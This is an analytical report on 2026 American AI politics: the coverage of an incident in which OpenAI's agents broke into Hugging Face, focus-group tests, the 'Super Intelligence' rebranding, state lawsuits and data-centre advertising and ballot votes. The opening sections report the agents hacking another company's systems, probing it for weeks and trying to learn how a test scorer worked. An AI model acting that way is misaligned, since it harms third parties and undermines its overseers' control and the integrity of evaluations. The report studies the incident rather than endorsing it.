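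Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked. In the popular version of the story, the agents stole the answers to the test, and OpenAI said something close to that in July. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and one described the hacking as "clearly unethical".

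Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another research non-profit. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the text. To get through more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say they chose some of the wording to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

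### How each side told the story

OpenAI's description of the break-in became graver over five weeks. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Hugging Face to address a "security incident". It called the incident unprecedented, but its main lesson was that security must keep pace with what models can do. On 26 August it called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said it should never have happened. It also admitted that an internal team had noticed the message board and unapproved internet access in late May. Axios (2026) put that admission in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

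The phrase "warning shot" is frightening, but it suits OpenAI better than "security failure" because it draws attention to future dangers that the whole industry shares rather than to the company that failed. OpenAI also said that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar abilities.

Safety advocates stressed the agents' indifference to rules. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in an interview for Brumfiel's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026) that the agents clearly understood they were solving the test in an unintended way but "just did not seem to care". Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited the break-in in September as a major reason to slow AI development. He warned that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, according to The Straits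 Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, concluded that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively.

Others played down the break-in. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected replies from the social network Bluesky. Some called the attack a marketing stunt, while others said that software has no intentions or that the models were imitating hacker stories in their training data. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answered that OpenAI had lost control of its models for days and that a company under attack hardly cares whether the attacker is sentient. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, gave a milder account, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

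A third group took the break-in seriously but blamed people. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing about agent "civilizations" and comparing one agent to Alexander the Great. She thought such language distracted readers from OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) gave reporters similar advice. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, and that panicked commentators had accepted the industry's story about how powerful the agents were.

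These critics weaken the case for fearing AI itself, but not the case for oversight. If a company ignored warning signs for weeks, that is a reason to require incident reports whether or not anyone believes in rogue AI.

### How much attention it drew

Nobody seems to have published a count of searches or news stories about the break-in, so it is hard to say how quickly attention faded. The dates of the coverage suggest that attention kept returning. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, which "prompted fresh calls for curbs", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Members of Congress soon proposed a "kill switch" for AI (Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*). Hugging Face's chief executive gave a television interview on 2 August (CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging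 Face calls last month's hack*, 2026). On 7 August, Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, was still reporting on the damage to OpenAI.

The two long reports of 26 August brought another round of coverage. In September an independent researcher found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. An AI incident can produce new headlines for months because investigators keep finding out more about what happened.

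Much of this attention came from journalists and specialists. When reporters asked Sam Altman whether the break-in had come up in his meetings with members of Congress, he answered "not really", according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, though he had an incentive to say so. The public alarm came in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Straits Times traced that alarm to both the break-in and Coxon, while Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traced it largely to Coxon. The break-in may have made Coxon's warning more believable, but no study separates the effects of the two.

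### The Engagious dial tests

In a dial test, people listen to a speech and continuously adjust a dial or on-screen slider to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Software plots the average setting over time. In an invented example, the average rises from 50 to 68 when the speaker promises to make companies report accidents, then drops to 41 when the speaker mentions extinction. A moderator can then ask people what bothered them. The test shows which sentence people reacted badly to, but not what they will think a week later.

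Engagious, a company that sells this kind of message testing, has run its dial tests online since 2020. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Each round included conservative and liberal men and women. The company doesn't say who paid for the tests.

The pro-safety script began with problems people already knew about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with six policies:

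- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would get more say over data centres.

In round one, Engagious used a script that gave people a reason to worry about catastrophe: Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For round two, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the break-in. It reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect", that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering, and that many were horrified.

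Most participants had not heard of the break-in, although OpenAI had admitted it more than three weeks earlier and national television had covered it. *State of the facts 2026* (2026), an AP-NORC poll of 1,036 adults that finished three days before round two, found that nearly two-thirds had tuned out political news. The focus groups are only a rough guide to how many Americans had missed the story. If 24 out of 40 randomly chosen people had not heard of it, the national share could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, and focus groups are not random samples. Even so, many ordinary people had apparently missed a story that preoccupied the AI industry for a month.

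Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which did badly. Participants did not believe its promises of far better health, longer lives, more food and a stronger economy. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

This is weak evidence about what companies could achieve. Engagious describes the script as a collection of weak arguments, whereas a company would test its arguments and keep the best. The promises Engagious lists also leave out the race with China, which worried conservatives in the same groups. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not bind China, although most of them supported a binding international agreement.

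### Did the break-in change their minds?

Engagious credits the break-in with the change between rounds. But the company was looking for the best pro-safety message, not testing the break-in's effect, so it changed several things at once.

| Part of the script | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The break-in |
| Effect on people's minds | AI makes people dumber | AI is dehumanising |
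| Science fiction | No open acknowledgement | An admission that the risks sound like Hollywood |

Any of these changes could have helped. Participants had rejected the claim about getting dumber because they didn't think it was true of themselves, and "dehumanising" scored much better. An audience annoyed early in a script may be hard to win back. Conservatives may also have distrusted Musk, Altman and Amodei in particular, in which case removing their names would have improved the script even if Engagious had put nothing in their place.

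The people in the groups may have differed too, because Engagious did not randomly assign them to a script. News in the weeks between the rounds is a less likely explanation, because most participants had missed the biggest AI story of those weeks. Engagious did not publish the number of participants or the dial scores, so nobody else can check how large the effect was.

A better test would randomly assign a few thousand people to four versions of the script: one with the executives' warnings, one with the break-in, one with both and one with neither. If the break-in version did better than the version with neither, the difference would be due to the event itself.

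Such a test would also need to include a reply from the other side. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that protect its customers so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. When it later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has an obvious interest in these results, but they are points a company would make to voters, and Engagious reports no test of the break-in story against them. Participants first heard about the break-in from a script written to worry them.

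Even if the break-in made catastrophe seem more plausible, it may not have raised support for oversight much, because participants in round one already supported all six policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. It might have made people care more about the policies, which would matter a great deal for an issue that voters rank so low, but Engagious does not report how important participants considered them.

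Participants' remaining doubts were about whether regulation would work, and a more frightening incident would not resolve them. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation but preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked.

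### The break-in as a focusing event

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills in the 1990s, used the term "focusing events" for sudden, rare events that do harm or show that greater harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn about at the same time. Such events can push a neglected problem onto the political agenda, and they are most useful to groups that are already organised and have proposals ready.

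The break-in was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse could follow. But policymakers and the public did not learn about it at the same time, since many people had still not heard of it a month later. It also injured no one and produced few pictures, whereas the suicides that newspapers linked to chatbots in 2025 had victims who could be named and pictured.

The attack horrified Engagious's participants, even though a company that stores datasets is remote from most people's lives. Perhaps a precedent can partly substitute for the personal experience that Trippenbach and colleagues consider so important. Films about rogue machines may also have helped, although those researchers expected them to be a handicap. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* without dismissing the danger as fiction. They could not use the resemblance to fiction as an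 objection because it was already acknowledged in the script.

Organised groups were quick to use the break-in, as Birkland's account would predict, but they had different aims. Hugging Face's chief executive said it proved that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with broad access to AI for defenders. His company had defended itself with Chinese open models because restrictions kept it from using the leading American ones. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, the chipmaker Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer described the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Safety advocates used the attack to argue for a slowdown, and in November California used it to sue OpenAI.

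## How governments enter the contest by renaming AI and suing OpenAI

When California sued OpenAI over the break-in, it told the public that a leading AI company had put people in danger. That same autumn, the federal government tried to make AI sound better by renaming it.

In July 2025 President Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial" because the technology was "pure genius", as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* On 14 September 2026, during the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Five days later he asked followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose a new name for AI from Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence.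 On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he had settled on a fourth name, Super Intelligence.

### The order and the reasons for it

The name became official policy on 29 September through the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy papers, and to "not acknowledge" the older terms "in any applicable setting". Existing regulations, contracts and grants can keep their wording, and the order doesn't bind companies, journalists or the public.

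The order changes only the label and keeps the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. It is broad enough to include a program that recommends which tax returns to audit. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

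The official reason for the new name is that today's systems far exceed what researchers imagined when they coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s. A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, adds that "artificial" wrongly implies that the technology only imitates human intelligence. Trump said the word sounded fake.

Reporters treated AI's unpopularity as the real motive, though neither document mentions it. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, wrote that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash would hold the technology back. The timing supports this view, since Trump signed the order hours after the companies' self-policing accord, which already had "Super Intelligence" in its title.

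The White House also launched a website, SI.gov. Its home page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, begins with the claim that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. The page promotes AI for scientific research, faster permits for data centres, exports of American technology, and a competition for schools. It applies the new name to orders that Trump signed in 2025, before he chose that name. Apart from a passing reference to "frontier security", it mentions no danger. The website therefore presents AI as a matter of rivalry and opportunity, as Build American AI does, but with the government's authority behind it.

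### Who adopted the name

Federal agencies mostly complied. By early December the Departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security had rewritten their websites, though traces of the old term remained, according to the Russian site 72news.ru, which summarised an article in *The Atlantic*. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the new term on 16 November. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using "AI" Despite Trump's Push* (2026). It had been called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

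On 8 October, Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) cited Axios's finding that the White House was still using the term itself.

Companies divided over whether to use the term "superintelligence". Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, and SpaceX's next results included a "Super Intelligence (SI)" segment with $7.6 billion in revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the term when presenting results, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI", according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*. Meta had already named its AI team Meta Superintelligence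 Labs in 2025.

Some company representatives told Lawler that they would say "SI" to the president and federal agencies, and others did not expect the word to spread any further. In *SIgh*, Siegler (2026) called the term a loyalty test that large companies had little choice but to pass. The behaviour of Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia supports this view. At the White House, he corrected himself after saying "AI" and promised to "get good at this". Before congressional committees in early December, he said "AI" 17 times and never said "SI".

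| Setting | New name | Old name |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov poll in late September: which is the better term? | 9% | 53% |
| Republican politicians' online posts about AI | About 1 in 12 | Most of the rest |
| Federal Reserve panel discussions | About 25 uses | 141 uses |
| Huang before Congress | 0 uses | 17 uses |

The last three rows come from a *Washington Post* analysis that other outlets reported. EconoTimes attributes all of the roughly 25 uses at the Federal Reserve to its chairman, Kevin Warsh, while IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* attributes them to the participants in general. If EconoTimes is right, Warsh, whom Trump picked as chairman, was the only person who used the new name in those discussions.

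Almost all Republican politicians had adopted Trump's "Gulf of America", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*, an unfriendly account of the same analysis. The gulf was probably easier to rename than AI because most politicians seldom mention it. They often talk about AI, and voters already know AI by its existing name.

On 28 November Trump attacked the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, would soon make his term, "super intelligence", mandatory. The SEC had announced no such rule. To create one, it would probably have to weigh the costs and benefits in a formal procedure, and companies could sue on free-speech grounds, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence'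 term* (2026). An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the SEC could not force companies to use particular wording. Bream kept saying "AI" and told viewers that "the questions are still the same" whatever people called it, IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* reports.

The campaign attracted attention, but much of it went to Trump's quarrel with a television presenter over the word. The quarrel gave people who had not been thinking about AI's benefits no reason to start.

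### A word that already had a meaning

Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. David Krueger, an AI professor who campaigns on AI risk and founded the advocacy group Evitable, uses the word in the same sense. He objected that such a system would be very difficult, if not impossible, to control, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*.

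The two meanings make official statements hard to interpret. If Super Intelligence is the technology that agencies already use, America doesn't need to race towards it. If it is the future system, the government is promising on SI.gov to build what Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2025 asked governments to ban. The confusion could also hurt safety advocates by making their proposal sound absurd, since a ban on superintelligence under the order's definition would cover the program that recommends tax audits.

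It is unknown whether the new name calms or frightens people. According to Lawler, it might calm them because it evokes the technology's promise without bringing layoffs and data centres to mind. Most voters have also probably never read a technical definition, and "super" is praise in everyday speech.

But there are good reasons to expect the opposite. Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax, and a name that makes AI sound real and powerful also makes its dangers easier to believe in. "Artificial" reminds people that they are dealing with a machine, which calmed some participants in the FrameWorks Institute's focus groups. "Super" suggests that the machine is better than they are, which is worrying for someone who already expects to lose a job to it.

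A new name can also quickly become associated with bad news. On 13 November a network fault grounded flights across the United States. A reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI could have caused it. Mullin replied that "we call it 'SI' around here" and added that he could not rule anything out. The government later said there was no evidence of a cyberattack, but many viewers had first heard the new name as a possible cause of a national emergency.

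Renaming AI may change how much people trust it as well as how much they fear it. The Tom's Guide columnist worried that people would check a chatbot's answers less carefully if they thought of it as superintelligent, which is plausible but untested.

YouGov's poll doesn't settle the matter, because YouGov asked people which term they thought was better, not how each term made them feel. It also ran the poll in the week of the order, when the new name was unfamiliar to almost everyone. As of early December, no experiment seems to have compared the two names, though it would be cheap to ask two random halves of a survey sample the same question about regulation with only the name changed.

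The closest thing to such a comparison happened by accident, in a survey that asks American businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The Census Bureau, which runs it, now uses the term "Super Intelligence" in the questionnaire, with a note giving the former name. Between 19 October and 1 November, 13.9% of businesses answered that they did not know, up from 9.6% in the previous survey. The share answering "no" fell by 3.9 percentage points, while the share answering "yes" fell by only 0.4. This is the pattern one would expect if firms that do not use AI were unsure what the new term meant. However, IBTimes UK notes that the data files do not show when the wording changed, so the rise may have another cause.

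### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Britain had already made a smaller change in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had set up the institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

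Kyle renamed an organisation rather than the technology, and his new name still suggested a threat, whereas Trump tried to replace that sense of threat with promise. But "security" brings to mind criminals and hostile states that misuse AI, while "safety" also covers a product that discriminates against its users or a system that nobody can control. The change was therefore a loss for campaigners against bias and, at least in name, for those who fear loss of control. It suited a government that wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, since a warning about criminals puts less blame on the companies.

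Kyle's change also drew less ridicule, probably because he did not ask anyone outside the government to talk differently. The audience for the change was mostly officials and companies, and few voters had heard of the institute under either name.

### Lawsuits as public messages

American states sent the opposite message from Trump's. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general (chief lawyers) of eight more states sued on 14 October. They alleged that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they accuse the chatbot of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence.

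OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The second part shifts attention from OpenAI to all AI companies, as did its description of the Hugging Face break-in as a "warning shot".

These suits are about what a company told its customers as well as what its product did. Public reassurances carry little risk for a company in an ordinary debate, but a state can use them as evidence in a lawsuit. If a company advertises a chatbot as a friendly helper for families, for example, the state can compare the advertisement with what the company knew.

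In its suit of 16 November, California instead alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Nobody was injured, so the state is asking the public to see a near miss as a wrong in itself, much as safety advocates do. The Los Angeles Times' headline was that the state alleges OpenAI "endangered the public by building AI without safeguards". People who read only the headline would not have learned OpenAI's defence.

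No published study measures whether the states' suits changed opinions, but an earlier private suit suggests such suits can at least attract attention. The rise in searches for "AI regulation" that Trippenbach and colleagues found in late August 2025 came just as Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. The suit gave reporters a named victim, a family and quotations from his conversations with the chatbot.

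### What a government can do to be heard, and what holds it back

A government that sues can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, while safety groups depend on leaks and whatever companies choose to publish. A lawsuit over the break-in could show who at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board beforehand and what they decided. Each new document can bring the story back into the news.

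States can also tell victims' stories with less legal risk than campaigners, because the law generally protects accusations in court papers from libel claims. A campaigner who made the same accusation in a video might have to defend it in court. A state can also ask for penalties or changes to a product, so a company has to respond even if the public has stopped listening. This matters for efficacy because some people in Engagious's focus groups doubted that anyone would enforce AI rules, and a state that wins in court gives them a reason to reconsider.

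The states' lawsuits against tobacco companies show how much governments can influence public messages about a risk by suing. Mississippi sued first, in 1994, and 46 states reached a joint settlement in 1998. The companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion, stop using cartoon characters in advertisements and release millions of pages of internal documents. Some of the money paid for commercials that used fear to discourage teenagers from smoking.

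It also took more than four years. By the time a court decides whether a 2026 chatbot was safe for children, OpenAI will have replaced it several times. Companies often settle before trial, and judges can keep documents sealed, so the public may never see the evidence.

Lawyers must have a factual basis for what they allege in a complaint, and the other side can challenge every claim. Trump didn't have to meet that standard when he called the forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030 a hoax on social media. The standard makes a complaint more believable than a campaign video but also limits what it can cover. A state can sue over a false promise about children's safety or an actual break-in, but it would struggle to sue over a forecast, so lawsuits will tend to draw attention to harms that have already occurred.

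Party politics limits governments too. Voters elect most state attorneys general, and many later run for higher office, so a company can dismiss their lawsuits as bids for publicity. That is harder when Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one are suing the same company. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to fight state AI laws, and any federal agency that wants to warn the public about AI now has to use the vocabulary of SI.gov.

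## Data-centre advertising and the November 2026 vote

In the autumn of 2026, while the White House was renaming AI, voters in much of the country were seeing campaign ads about data centres. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports figures from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. Campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on ads about data centres during the general election, and almost all of the ads were negative. Democrats spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. When Axios asked AdImpact for a commercial that made an openly positive case for data centres, the company could not find one.

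More than half of the $173 million, about $95 million, went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing. But viewers saw far more ads about other subjects. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* projects $11.6 billion in political advertising of all kinds, including primaries, and $173 million is about 1.5% of that.

Online ads were just as one-sided. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, reports that the Absecon Group, a political strategy firm, counted ads on Meta's and Google's platforms. Of the 685 campaigns that had taken a clear position by late September, 636 criticised data centres or wanted more regulation of them, and 10 defended them. Hundreds of the critics were Republicans, so the parties differed more in how much they spent than in what they said.

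### The favourable ads that AdImpact did not name

Some ads promoted data centres. DeSmog, a climate news site, found that Build American AI had ordered at least $2.5 million of television ads in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas between 7 September and 24 October (Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026)). The group's spokesman confirmed a total of more than $5 million. One ad told Ohioans that data centres had brought the state over $40 billion in investment and more than 95,000 jobs.

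Neither AdImpact nor DeSmog explains the discrepancy, but they were most likely looking at different kinds of advertising. Build American AI's commercials endorsed no candidate, and the group described them to the Federal Communications Commission as "non-candidate issue ads". AdImpact was counting midterm election ads, so it may have left out such commercials.

Adding the missing $5.1 million in ads to AdImpact's total would still leave favourable ads at only about 3% of it. In Ohio, Democrats alone outspent Build American AI by roughly 11 to 1.

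Companies had also advertised before the election season. In late 2025 Meta spent at least $5 million in a month on television ads about its investment in infrastructure and jobs, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech Ramps Up Propaganda Blitz As AI Data Centers Become Toxic* (2025). The article is hostile to the technology companies and draws on reporting by Politico. Meta showed its small-town commercials in Washington and nine state capitals, which suggests that it was mainly trying to reach lawmakers.

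Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) repeats an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes data centres, that technology companies and their allies outspent local citizens' campaigns by about 100 to 1. This could be true of the local ballot measures even though critics dominated the ads in candidate races. But the group has a stake in the dispute, and the article gives no dollar figures to check.

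### What the ads argued

An NPR analysis in KERA News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that the two parties made much the same case through August: data centres get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need restraining. An ad for David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, promised to "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket". Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate in Florida, promised to protect families from data centres that "jack up utility rates". Michael Franz, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, said the subject let Democrats talk about the environment and Republicans attack big corporations, while both talked about the cost of living.

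Democratic ads also used data centres as evidence of corruption. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) describes ads that linked Republicans to donations from technology billionaires, tax breaks for their companies and the White House ballroom they helped pay for. It found "tech accountability" messages from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns across 136 races: 100 for the House, 19 for governor and 17 for the Senate.

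The researchers searched the captions of television and radio broadcasts from 1 July to 30 October for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online" near a political disclaimer. They also searched Meta's and Google's ad libraries. A race counted if it had a single matching ad, even one that did not mention data centres. The figure of 136 therefore indicates how widely the subject spread but does not measure how much voters heard about it.

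The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies and wants Democrats to believe they have found a winning message. It argues that any ads it missed only strengthen its case. That is true of the number of races, but not necessarily of the ratio between the parties. Its online search prioritised candidates and groups such as the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly supports Democrats, so it may have missed more Republican ads than Democratic ones.

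Warnings about AI itself were a lesser theme. The Tech Oversight Project mentions ads "warning of AI's dangers" but doesn't say how many there were, and the search terms it lists would have missed an ad about rogue AI that mentioned neither data centres nor Big Tech. Nobody seems to have counted ads about loss of control. Their apparent scarcity is striking because campaigns chose to talk about electricity bills even after extinction was widely covered in the news in September. By NPR's count, they had spent just over $45 million on data-centre ads by the end of August, so most of the $173 million must have been spent in September and October.

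### The local votes

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in all but one. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes these figures from Ballotpedia, an election encyclopedia, and from results gathered by CNBC. Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

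Other totals differ because trackers counted different sets of measures and published at different times. Redbud Consulting counted at least 45 measures, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026). By the day after the election, Ballotpedia had found at least 50 for the whole of 2026. Voters had decided 47 of those and chosen tighter limits in 46 (Chen, 2026, in *Election results 2026*).

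Many of the measures fell well short of a ban. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* lists temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use, requirements for a public vote before construction, and advisory votes with no direct effect. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), is therefore wrong, though the article mentions at least six localities that voted for bans.

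More than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions, so the votes tended to take place where opponents had already organised. Mother Jones reported that 77% of voters across all the measures sided against data centres, but a random sample of American towns might have produced a smaller majority.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of roughly 800 people, where residents voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large developments (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor, who opposed the measure, rejected the idea that it was a simple referendum on data centres. The measure would not have changed the approval of the large data centre already under construction there.

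Harwood is still interesting because the other side ran a campaign. The mayor and the chamber of commerce urged people to vote no, and a councilman feared that the developer would try to take its site, and the tax revenue, out of the city. Michael Swartz, who had led the petition and paid for its advertising himself, told the newspaper that the official ballot wording was so unfavourable that "even I would've voted no". The research on competing frames suggests that opposition should weaken when people hear a strong local argument for the project. But this was one town with 430 voters, and opinion there may have been different from the start.

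### The AI networks stay away from close races

The two AI super PAC networks spent heavily in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to the contested general-election races that could decide control of Congress, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. Leading the Future, the larger network, spent modestly and mostly on safe seats.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data-centre build-out. The Tech Oversight Project recorded an ad in North Carolina that criticised a candidate for having the backing of an AI super PAC. But unpopularity is not the only possible reason. A network can gain allies in Congress more reliably by supporting likely winners, and it may also be saving money for later campaigns.

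The 5% figure also leaves out Build American AI's commercials in Ohio, because such issue ads do not appear in the election spending records that Sledge used. The industry kept advertising during the campaign but moved some of its money to ads that named no candidate. Elon Musk, who owns one of the largest AI data centres, also spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI, according to Mother Jones. His political interests go far beyond AI, so nobody can say how much of that sum to count as part of this contest.

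### How much voters cared

In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. That looks like a sharp rise for an issue that ranked eleventh of 16 in Pew's survey of the same year.

Part of the leap comes from how the question was asked. Voters could call as many issues crucial or major as they liked, and Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten said this of the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared human extinction.

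CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result and adds that AI data centres were not the most important issue. NBC and CBS were probably reporting the same interviews, because one firm, SSRS, conducted the exit polls for a group of media organisations, according to Asianet Newsable. A separate Marquette University poll of Wisconsin voters, described by The Free Press Journal, found strong opposition to data centres, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

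Another figure, a rise in AI's salience from 7% to 21%, is credited to Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025) measures salience by asking about 1,000 registered voters to choose the five issues that mattered most for the president and Congress. The leading issue got 57%, and three near the bottom got 7% each. This December 2025 survey predates the reported rise and cannot confirm it. If the rise is right, about four in five voters still left AI out of their top five.

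These measures all suggest that AI mattered to more voters by November than a year earlier, although it remained well behind the economy. Three years of warnings from safety advocates had not produced a similar increase. Electricity bills and plans for nearby data centres gave people a reason to care that they could see for themselves.

### Did the ads move voters?

Most of the shift against data centres came before most of the advertising. A September 2025 poll cited by Fortune (2025) found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby. Heatmap polled repeatedly about local data centres, so its results can be roughly compared with the growth of the ads. The last row uses NBC's exit poll, which covers only people who voted.

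| Date | Opposed to a data centre in their community | Data-centre advertising |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | About as many as in favour | No figure |
| May 2026 | 71% | Between a handful of mentions in January and 62 in June |
| August 2026 | 75% | About 164 mentions that month |
| November 2026 | 76% | $173 million over the general election |

Opposition rose by more than 20 points when there were few ads and hardly changed while campaigns were spending most of their money. The polls used different questions and samples, so they could hide a change of a few points, and opposition may have been close to its ceiling by August. But ads that voters had not yet seen cannot explain their views in May.

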